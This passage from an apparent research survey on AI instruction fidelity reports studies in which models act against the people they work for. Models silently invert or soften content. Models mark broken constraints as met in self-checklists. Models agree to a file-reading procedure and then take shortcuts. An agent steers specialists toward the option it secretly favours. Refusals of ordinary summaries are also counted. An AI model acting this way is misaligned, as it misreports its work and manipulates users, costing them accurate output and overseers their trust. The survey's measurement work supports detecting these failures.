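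Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models and intermediate versions. All of them did well on the confirming documents, so they could summarise texts of this kind. The instruction and the rest of the document stayed the same, so the claim itself must have caused the drop. Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap, for example, grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion.

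The FaithGap may not reveal a change that affects both confirming and opposing documents. When Zahraei and colleagues told Claude Sonnet to reason step by step before summarising, its faithfulness on opposing documents fell from 66.7% to 10.3%. Its faithfulness on confirming documents also fell, to 42.4%, so the gap hardly changed, at 32.1 points. Claude began treating many of the documents as parodies or thought experiments, including some with correct but surprising claims. Testers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

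The written reasoning gives some evidence of judgement. On opposing documents, 65.1% of Claude's reasoning justified not reporting the claim on the grounds that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. GPT-4o's most common failure was reasoning that never mentioned whether the claim was true, which gave readers no warning that the summary would change the claim.

### Other formats and real posts

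The problem also occurs in tasks other than summarization. Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to answer a question from the document, decide whether the document supported a claim, and extract the document's conclusion verbatim. Claude Sonnet's gap reached 45.4 points on extraction, although copying a sentence should be the easiest of these tasks. All of these tests reused the same documents, so they don't show what happens in translation or long conversations.

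The documents report large studies confirming obvious falsehoods, so a model could reasonably suspect a joke or a test. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also had seven models summarize 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With the basic prompt, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model.

Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses, so high rates of it may depend on the formal templates. Hedging became the main failure, though some of it may be harmless, because "the author claims" is a natural way to report an informal post.

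The experiments also used models that are no longer current. Zahraei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in May 2026, and the open models had at most 70 billion parameters.

### The effect of preference training

Some developers publish versions of a model from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes next, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

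| Model | FaithGap after fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

A later stage of reinforcement learning with program checks didn't close the gap in either family.

The kind of failure changed too. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, Tulu 3 70B faithfully summarized 90.9% of the opposing documents before DPO and 36.3% after it. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, and most of the new failures replaced faithful summaries. Hedging also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trained away the hedges that would have made the changes visible.

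The researchers first suspected the safety training data, since it teaches models not to spread harmful claims. To test this, they trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without that data.

| Training data | FaithGap after fine-tuning | FaithGap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |
| Safety data removed | 8.7 points | 20.2 points |

Most of the gap remained when the safety data was removed. The effect was larger than average on safety topics, where removing the data made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful. On facts and mathematics, faithfulness fell slightly. Safety training therefore explains part of the problem on safety topics, but the model's own knowledge seems to matter more elsewhere.

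In another experiment, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of an opposing document was the preferred answer, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell by about half, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers affects faithfulness. The result doesn't show that the original pairs penalised faithful summaries. In fact, a reward model for Tulu 3, which scores answers by how well they match such preferences, rated the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on subjective ones.

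### Telling the model to be faithful

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be faithful. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document stated, without adding their own knowledge, opinion or judgement.

The models' overall scores improved by a median of 8.8 percentage points. GPT-4o improved by 17.5 points and Llama 3.1 70B by 17.2. But five of the 15 models became less faithful, and only five scored above 93% with the new instruction.

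Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on topics such as social bias fell by 26.3 points under the new prompt, which banned disclaimers along with corrections. Before, the model had often reported the claim on these topics and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Someone who wants an exact summary could instead ask the model to report the claim as written and put any objection in a note below it.

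### Two instructions with equal authority

A model may also have to choose between instructions. *Silent Arbitration*, published in November 2026, put two opposing personas in a system prompt, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, or a buyer and a seller. It gave them equal authority and set no rule for resolving conflicts.

The experiment had eight such pairs, each with 20 tasks that could be answered on either side, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Five small or mid-sized models answered each task three times. In a separate prompt, the models were asked directly whether the two personas were compatible.

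| Response | Asked about compatibility | Given an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the personas are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions a tension only | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

So the models could usually recognise the conflict, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks gave no sign of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the compatibility question was specifically about the conflict. A user who wants advice on a bet may not need to hear about the system prompt, especially if a developer wrote it and the user can't see it.

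Responses that took a position didn't always make it obvious. Across the prompts with two personas, 45% of responses followed one persona and dropped the other, 30% looked like a compromise, 23% answered separately for each persona, and 2% refused. A judge model also scored every response from −2 to +2, with one persona at each end, and placed 35% of the apparent compromises away from the midpoint. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

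The models gave separate answers more often when the prompt introduced the personas one after the other ("As A… As B…"), and took one side more often when it blended their traits into a single description. The difference between these framings was almost nine times as large as the difference between paraphrases of a single framing.

The prompt didn't specify which persona should take priority, so none of these responses broke a clear instruction. Silent arbitration differs in this way from softening a payment term, but in both cases the reader doesn't learn that the model made a choice.

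Stating which source takes priority can settle such conflicts. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents 40 software projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code flagged the mismatch in all but one of its 80 runs but still used the file's outdated convention, so an agent can disclose a conflict without resolving it the way the user wants. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents.

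### What each design can show about cause

AlShikh's test shows that the choice of model matters, because all 15 models received the same work orders. It can't show why, because Claude differs from the other models in its training data and drafting style, among other things, and the reported results don't separate the effects of these differences.

FaithConflict comes closer to identifying a cause. It uses the pairs to trace the change in behaviour to the claim, and the retraining experiment to trace part of that change to the preference data. But those results don't necessarily explain AlShikh's, because a model that softens a harsh payment term isn't correcting a false claim. It might be protecting one of the parties or copying the wording of milder contracts.

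*Silent Arbitration* shows that the models can recognise the conflict, so the missing disclosures must have another explanation. The models might fail to notice the conflict while working on a task, or notice it and not mention it. A tester could add an instruction to report any conflict between the personas before answering. If the models then report nearly all the conflicts, they can notice them during a task, and it is more likely that they left them out because they weren't asked to disclose them.

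### Counting refusals, flagged changes and silent changes

Models with similar failure rates can fail in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the DPO version of Tulu 3 70B had FaithGaps of 32.3 and 31.2 points. But on safety topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently inverted 1.3%, while Tulu silently inverted 46.9%. Users would notice Claude's refusals, but many of Tulu's users would come away believing the opposite of what the document claimed was its position.

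The three studies also draw the line in different places:

| Output | AlShikh | Zahraei and colleagues | *Silent Arbitration* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what was asked and adds a separate note | acceptable | faithful | no equivalent |
| Changes the main text and flags the change | not silent, but may break the standard | usually unfaithful | conflict mentioned |
| Refuses | treatment not stated in the abstract | unfaithful | separate category |
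| Changes the main text without a flag | silent override | unfaithful | no conflict mentioned |

AlShikh's 42.8% can't be compared with Zahraei and colleagues' 32.3 points, even though both describe Claude models. AlShikh's figure is a rate of unflagged changes, while Zahraei and colleagues' is a difference between two rates and includes refusals and visible corrections.

With the incident report, the engineer has to try again after a refusal, but can quickly accept or reject a flagged change. A silent change does no harm until someone acts on it, and readers may not catch it before then. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal analysis chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agent argued openly for each option, so the specialists had more opportunity to object than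 someone reading a finished draft.

For each output, a tester should record whether the model did what was asked, refused, made a flagged change or made a silent one, and should list missing responses separately. The tester can judge whether a flagged change was a good idea without altering these counts. A flag has to identify the specific change. If an engineer asked for payment retries to be turned off and the model left them on, "I made some small improvements" is too vague to count as a flag.

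## Which reading of an instruction is the right one

In the last chapter, "Switch off automatic retries, except for payments" counted as a silent change. But suppose the engineer meant only the retries that flooded the database, and payment retries run on a separate system. The exception would then match what the engineer wanted, even though the notes don't mention it. A tester has to decide what the instruction meant before scoring the sentence.

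The tester can hold the model to the stated words or to the purpose behind them.

### The case for the stated words

If a model follows the literal wording of a request, the engineer can predict what the report will contain and check it afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the request can do the same, including an auditor who has never met the engineer. Checking a report against its purpose requires finding out what the engineer intended, and the engineer may describe that intention differently after reading the report.

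Mistakes are also easier to trace with a literal model. If the engineer forgets to ask for an impact section, the model leaves it out, and the engineer adds a line to the request. If the model instead guesses which sections the engineer wants, a missing section could be due to the request or the guess, and better wording may not help.

It also matters who decides on a payment term, because the person who negotiated it may have reasons that aren't in the work order and will have to answer for the contract. Even if a model guessed such terms correctly nine times in ten, a firm with 1,000 contracts would end up with 100 wrong ones and no record of which they were.

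A tester who judges a model by the words of an instruction can still take ordinary usage into account. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Few English speakers would take the sentence that way, so the tester can still call the result a failure. This approach is much harder to apply to requirements that the instruction leaves out altogether.

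### The case for the purpose

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that adds the retry as requested will charge customers twice. The instruction is clear, but the user didn't know enough to write a better one.

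Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for an agent's ability to work out what a task really requires from the instruction and the project together. In their sample of 100 real sessions with coding agents, which averaged 17 user messages each, human annotators found that 56% of the initial instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators also judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements before the user stated them.

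The annotators counted a requirement as inferable if evidence for it had appeared at any point before the user mentioned it, including in errors and results from the agent's own work. The agent may therefore not have been able to infer all of the 52% at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was. By the same count, an agent could not have inferred the other 48%.

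For a controlled test, Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, which has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all five. The requirements come from what the project needs rather than from the prompt. The short version of the instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks and one or two in the rest.

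Agents worked under three conditions. In the first two, they received the short instruction and were told either to treat it as the complete specification or to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. In the third, they received an instruction with all five requirements and were also told to investigate. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Short instruction, taken literally | Short instruction, taken as evidence | The same, after four attempts | Full instruction |
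|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

Across the eight frontier models, the success rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the short instruction than with the full one. Much of that drop follows from the design, because an agent with the short instruction has to get at least three unstated requirements right. The first two columns are more informative about the two views. The share of individual requirements met on the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points higher for agents that treated the instruction as evidence than for agents that took it literally, although the user's words were the same.

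After each failed attempt, a simulated user described a visible problem, such as an order charged twice, and the agent tried again. This helped some models a great deal, but in a real shop the user would learn about such a problem from customers.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by agents meant to infer the missing requirements. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and stuck to it. In 10, the agent implemented the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. These failures can support both views, since the agents in the first group made up requirements and those in the second relied too much on the user.

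### Answering without enough information

A model that interprets an instruction by its purpose also has to detect when that purpose is unclear. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta) tested this with 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. The study counted a response as over-compliance if it gave substantive content when the prompt called for a clarifying question, a refusal or a deferral.

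The four models did this 58.0% to 98.8% of the time. Gupta ran every prompt under two system prompts, one of which included an instruction to ask for clarification where needed. Only GPT-4.1 mini over-complied less when given that instruction.

The definition of failure matters a lot here. Suppose a user asks for "the report" when there are two, and the model picks the latest one and says so. Because this response contains substantive content, a broad definition could count it as a failure, though many users would prefer it to a clarifying question. Gupta's revised analysis used both a broad and a strict definition, and over-compliance remained widespread.

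The revision also removed the original finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 had seemed to fall into a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts. Gupta gave each prompt its own session and found that running the prompts one after another in the same conversation had caused the pattern.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) deliberately removed half of the user's final message from prompts. On 26 of 50 such prompts, none of the four models gave a confident answer that ignored the gap, while on 3 prompts all four did. In total, 51 of the 200 answers (about 26%) failed in this way. The rate also changed with the judge, so judges can disagree on what a good response looks like even when the gap is deliberate.

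### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". But it bars them from pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself.

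OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". In a passage of the new text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises both a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user may later regret an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

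Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approves of much of this but complains that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer. Such examples give little guidance on the cases a fidelity tester needs help with, where an instruction's wording conflicts with its apparent purpose.

Anthropic faces the same trade-off with the rules it writes for its model Claude. When it introduced Claude's constitution, it wrote that specific rules can make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and relies mostly on judgement elsewhere. This passage concerns Anthropic's instructions to Claude, so it doesn't settle how literally Claude should take a user's instructions.

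Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and AlShikh's override rates for Claude suggest that the gap can be wide.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft centres on human control. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. So if a model needs the server logs to find the exact error message but has no permission to open them, it should report that the message is missing rather than use someone else's password, even if the engineer wants a complete report.

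### Follow, ask, announce

A compromise between the two views is for the model to follow clear instructions, request clarification of unclear ones, and flag any departure. This keeps most of the predictability of the first view, because the output either matches the instruction's wording or comes with a notice that it doesn't. It also lets the model use information about the instruction's purpose.

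Asking takes the engineer's time, however. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its reading, and answering a question would take the engineer a minute. If a wrong guess about a draft would waste ten minutes, guessing wastes one minute on average (0.1 × 10), about the same as asking. If a wrong guess would delete a log that takes eight hours to rebuild, guessing wastes 48 minutes on average, and the model should ask.

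The 2025 Model Spec had a similar rule. When intent was unclear, the model could make a safe guess and state its assumptions, but it had to check before taking actions that could have serious consequences. OpenAI also warned that users asked to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything automatically.

The payment example is a harder case for the compromise. "Add a retry module" looks clear, so the model has no obvious reason to ask. Asking might not help either, because in TiGanEval the simulated user answers from the same incomplete understanding that produced the instruction. The model has to read the logs. It can then add the requested retry, make sure that each order is charged only once, and explain the extra check, which is easy to inspect.

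If the logs showed that no retry could work safely, the agent should say so before changing the checkout. Announcing a departure from the instruction along with the result is enough for a draft, which the user can still edit, but when an action takes effect immediately, the user may read the announcement only after customers have lost money.

### Four prompts, three ways to score them

The differences are easier to see with requests about the incident report.

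| Request | By the stated words | By the purpose | Follow, ask, announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: "List exactly the three actions in the notes." | The three actions | The three actions, and perhaps a fourth that the outage clearly calls for | The three actions, with any suggestion in a separate note |
| Underspecified: "Make the report shorter." | Any shorter report | A shorter report that keeps what its readers need | The same, with a line on what the model cut |
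| Contradictory: "Include all three actions, but list only two." | No report can pass | Whichever version best fits the report's use | A question, or one version that names the conflict |
| Harmful: "Move the start of the outage to after midnight so that customers can't claim refunds." | The false time | The false time, if the purpose is the engineer's | An open refusal |

For the clear request, a fourth action in the main list would pass under the purpose view and fail under the other two. In cases like this, the tester's choice of view changes the model's score.

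Taken literally, an underspecified request to shorten a text tests very little, because deleting one word would satisfy it. To get a meaningful result, a tester has to add a requirement, such as a 150-word limit, or accept several readings and check whether the model stated which one it chose.

On the literal view, no report can correctly fulfill the contradictory request, but a tester can still give credit for pointing out the conflict. *RefusalBench* (2025) does this with contradictory sources. In one item, the question is whether a toy is safe for children under three, and the text includes statements that it is and that it isn't. The expected response is to refuse because of the contradiction. An answer that reports both statements might serve a parent just as well, so the tester should decide in advance whether to accept it.

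Interpretation can't resolve the harmful request, because its wording and purpose both clearly require the false time. The model needs a separate rule about harm that takes priority over the request. A fidelity test can leave such prompts to a safety test, but it should still record how the model declined. If the model quietly keeps the true time and returns the report as finished, the engineer will believe the change was made.

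### Keeping a test to clear instructions

A tester who wants to measure fidelity alone can avoid much of this dispute by using only lawful requests with one reasonable reading, as AlShikh set out to do. TiGanEval does something similar in its full-instruction condition, which states every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.8% of the individual requirements in that condition and 48.8% when it had to find most of them itself. A tester could not tell from a single score mixing the two conditions whether the model had trouble following requirements or finding them.

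The tester's own opinion that a prompt is clear isn't worth much, because the person who wrote it already knows what it means. A better method is to give the prompt and its source material to several people before any model has answered. Each of them writes down what a correct output must contain, and the tester groups the answers by reading. For each prompt,

agreement = pairs of people who chose the same reading / all pairs

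Five people make ten pairs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Instruction | How the five people split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote the error message verbatim." | 5 | 10/10 = 100% |
| "State how long the outage lasted." | 4 and 1 | 6/10 = 60% |
| "Make the report shorter." | 2, 2 and 1 | 2/10 = 20% |

In the second row, four people might count until the checkout was working again, and one until the last delayed order went through. The tester can fix this prompt by stating the end point. For the prompt in the third row, the tester has to add a requirement or move the prompt to a different test.

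Keeping only the prompts that all five people read the same way also removes some clear ones. If each person carelessly misreads a clear prompt 5% of the time, all five will get it right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the tester would discard nearly a quarter of the clear prompts. Asking the person who disagreed to explain their answer usually shows whether they made a mistake or the prompt has a second reading.

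People should agree on the reading before they see any outputs, because disagreements about an output can have causes other than an unclear instruction. Suppose all five agree that the first action must tell Dana Okafor to switch off the retries, but they split over whether "disable retries where possible" does that. The instruction is clear and the output is borderline, so the prompt can stay. If they had already disagreed about which retries the engineer meant, the score would be unreliable however carefully they judged the outputs.

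The tester should report how many prompts this process removed. If 60 of 200 requests had more than one reading, a fidelity rate for the other 140 is weak evidence of how the model handles unclear requests, and real users may send many of those. The tester can use the 60 in a second test that gives credit for a useful question or a stated assumption. That test also requires people to agree on when a question is better than a guess.

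People who agree on what an instruction means may all have missed the same thing. Five colleagues may share a habit that the user doesn't have, so it helps to ask the original author where possible. Five people who saw only the words "Add a retry module to pay again" would probably read them the same way, so the prompt would pass the filter. An agent that added the retry and charged customers twice would pass too. Someone has to read the payment logs or run the code to find that problem.

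## Fidelity over long conversations, edits and agent tasks

Suppose the engineer tells the model never to name a customer, then spends an hour asking for revisions of the incident report. The twentieth version must still follow that instruction. If the engineer asks for one date to be corrected, the other dates must stay the same. And if an agent is supposed to read each of fifty log files separately before writing the Cause section, even an excellent Cause section doesn't show whether the agent did so.

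To settle any of these cases, a tester needs the final text and the latest request, along with the earlier messages, the previous version of the report or a record of what the agent did.

### Fifty turns with the same instruction

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They took constraints, such as a ban on pronouns, from real conversations and removed those that models usually satisfied without being told. A judge model then checked each response against every constraint in force at that point. The table shows how far the share of fully compliant responses fell between the first turn and the last.

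| Constraints | Average drop, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | just over 11% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the effect of a long conversation, because it compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three. But once all three were in force, models also did worse than when they had received all three at the start, so instructions that arrive one by one seem harder to follow.

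When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation. Their accuracy fell again over the following turns, often faster than it had at the start.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the software removed the oldest turns, which could include the constraint. This may explain some of the failures, but it can't explain the drop in the random mix, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

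The judge was also somewhat strict. In a separate test, it failed 11.5% of answers that met their constraint. That lowers the scores, especially with three constraints, but it should affect the first and last turns about equally.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

These declines may occur because the model forgets the instruction. Kruthof (2026) tested this in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* using DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs. Each brief has a list of banned moves and five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. Seven models wrote research proposals under four conditions.

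| Condition | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Asks for one proposal |
| Neutral | Writes "Continue." over six turns |
| Pressure | Makes requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component" over six turns |
| Pressure with checkpoints | Makes the same requests, but has the model go back over the brief after turns 2 and 4 |

The published data contain 2,146 runs. Kruthof's revised analysis leaves out 30 from an abandoned pilot, so it uses 2,116.

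A judge model scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 for how well it kept to the constraints, with 4 meaning it respected all of them. The average was about 0.33 points lower under pressure than in the neutral condition, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the drop. "Continue." isn't completely neutral, though, since it invites the model to elaborate.

To test whether the models still had access to the constraints, Kruthof made a copy of the conversation after each of the first five turns. In the copy, the model had to restate the objective, the constraints and the banned moves. Its answer never went back into the real conversation, so it couldn't serve as a reminder. A run counted as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate but the final proposal scored below 4.

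The table shows this rate for four of the models under pressure, according to two judges. The last column comes from a separate check of each constraint.

| Model | Knows but violates, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Knows but violates, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
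| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

Llama met about 85% of the individual constraints. Its 93.4% is so high because one lapse is enough for a whole run to count, as with any prompt-level score. The Opus judge also rated most of the lapses as mild, giving 91% of the counted runs a 3, which means that the proposal stretched a constraint.

People were stricter than the judge model. Of the 486 constraints both assessed, people marked 61 as stretched or violated by the proposal, and the judge marked 26. People rated 27 of their 61 as outright violations, while the judge rated none of its 26 that way. By the human labels, the share of proposals with a violation rose from 7.7% for single answers to 36.6% under pressure, so the effect of pressure doesn't depend on the judge model's labels.

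The "knows but violates" rate doesn't measure that effect by itself, because it includes failures that would have happened anyway. In a small pilot with coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a rate of 80% under pressure, but it had already broken or stretched a constraint in 19 of 20 single answers.

### What the restatements rule out

The results are strong evidence against the simplest kind of forgetting, in which the model no longer has access to the constraints. The longest conversations filled only 6.3% of the context window. Every model could restate the constraints accurately, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only after Kruthof gave it enough space to finish its answers.

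The timing doesn't suggest gradual forgetting either. When Kruthof scored Flash-Lite's proposals turn by turn, nearly 90% of the decline over the first five turns came at turn 2, right after the first request for changes. If forgetting were the cause, checkpoints that went back over the brief should have fixed it. They lowered the "knows but violates" rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama.

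But a correct restatement doesn't show that the model took the constraint into account while writing. The brief was still in the conversation, so the model could copy the constraint when asked, even if it had overlooked those lines while making the proposal more novel.

The model may also have prioritized the newest request. "Add one more component" conflicts with a limit on resources, and a person might reasonably assume that the user no longer cares about the limit, but they should then mention the conflict. Across five commercial models, Kruthof found 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint, and the model openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of them.

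The final prompt asked for a checklist of constraints. In 223 of the 282 cases, the model marked the broken or stretched constraint as met, and it flagged no departures in any checklist. Some of these may be honest disagreements about what counts as stretching a constraint, but a tester still shouldn't accept the model's own checklist as evidence of compliance.

### Reversing an edit to find the damage

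An edit has to make the requested change and preserve everything else. For a small edit, a program can check both. If an engineer asks a model to change Tomasz Zielinski's deadline in a report to 21 March, the program changes that date in the original report and compares the result with the model's version.

This doesn't work when an edit affects most of the document and nobody has written the correct result. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) instead ask for an edit and then for its reverse. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. The merged ledger should match the original.

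In symbols, the model *M* turns the original document *s* into an edited document *t*, then turns *t* into a reconstruction *ŝ*:

*t* = *M*(*s*, edit)

*ŝ* = *M*(*t*, reverse edit)

score = similarity(*s*, *ŝ*)

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles and sheet music, and has a separate program to score similarity for each. The recipe program penalises a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g but accepts 0.2 kg. GPT-5.4, used as a general judge, was a poor substitute for these programs. Among reconstructions of roughly the right length, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores.

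Laban and colleagues put 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row, which makes 20 edits.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost an average of about 25% on a weighted similarity score, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

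Large single losses account for about 80% or more of each model's total damage, while many other round trips were nearly perfect. Someone who finds no problems in the first few edits could therefore still miss a serious error later. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which is easier to notice than the altered content stronger models tended to leave.

The kind of document mattered too. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved practically everything, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them, though the tools were basic and a better set-up might have helped.

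Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.4 scored nearly five times as high as GPT-4o, which is 16 months older.

### One edit in six was only partly done

A model that returned the document unchanged both times would get a perfect score. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models had attempted 12,409 of the individual edits. In 93.8% of cases, the models had attempted at least part of the instruction.

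But in 16.7% of cases, the model carried out only part of the requested edit. Laban and colleagues describe these as simplified versions of the edit. For example, a model told to split the ledger and convert the amounts to euros might only split it. This is reinterpretation drift, and the round trip can hide it because a simpler edit is usually easier to reverse. Even among round trips that scored 98% or more, 9.5% of the edits were partial.

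The one-in-six figure isn't an estimate for everyday editing. Laban and colleagues deliberately sampled from every range of scores, including the worst. Some edits also came late in a run, when earlier errors had damaged the document.

A tester can't tell from a low score whether the edit or its reverse caused the damage. The method also can't test a request such as "make this more readable", which has no single correct reverse. To test instruction fidelity, the tester also has to check the intermediate document, *t*, against the edit instruction.

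### Side effects of rewriting

Rewriting for style needs a different test, because almost every sentence may change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length before and after a rewrite, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They separated two kinds of error: changing the requested property by the wrong amount, and changing something else.

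Suppose the engineer wants the summary to be easier to read but no less formal.

| | Before | Requested | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Formality | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The model reduced the difficulty by 0.15 instead of 0.20. It also reduced the formality by 0.15, which nobody requested. The two measures are:

miscalibration = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

side effects = 0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.71

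The second measure divides the unrequested change by the total distance moved. A value of 0.71 means the text moved as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.718, the best in its family. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

This median comes from requests to change three of the four properties at once. Side effects include changes to properties that should have stayed the same and imbalances among the requested changes, such as making a text much shorter but barely more formal when the user wanted equal changes.

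A simpler test with two properties avoids this problem. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama also tended to make it more formal. The two often go together in ordinary writing, but a text can be both difficult and informal. Chang and colleagues tried more detailed prompts, including some that told the model not to change anything else, but large side effects remained.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match the requested values more closely. Its average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids all side effects but doesn't do the task. After training, it stopped copying. As with reversed edits, a measure of what the model preserved is useful only alongside a measure of what it changed.

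The models in this study are all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current ones.

### Instructions about how to do the work

An agent can produce the right result by the wrong method. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave models folders of 50 files and a procedure, such as opening each file individually. Shin then compared what each model said it would do with the log of its tool calls, which the software writes every time the model uses a tool:

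compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees − share in which it complies

When given a plain request, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but took the shortcut every time. None of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions with that wording. The table shows how compliance changed for four of them with other wordings.

| Model | Plain request | Request from "a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "Do NOT batch read" |
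|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% | 0% |
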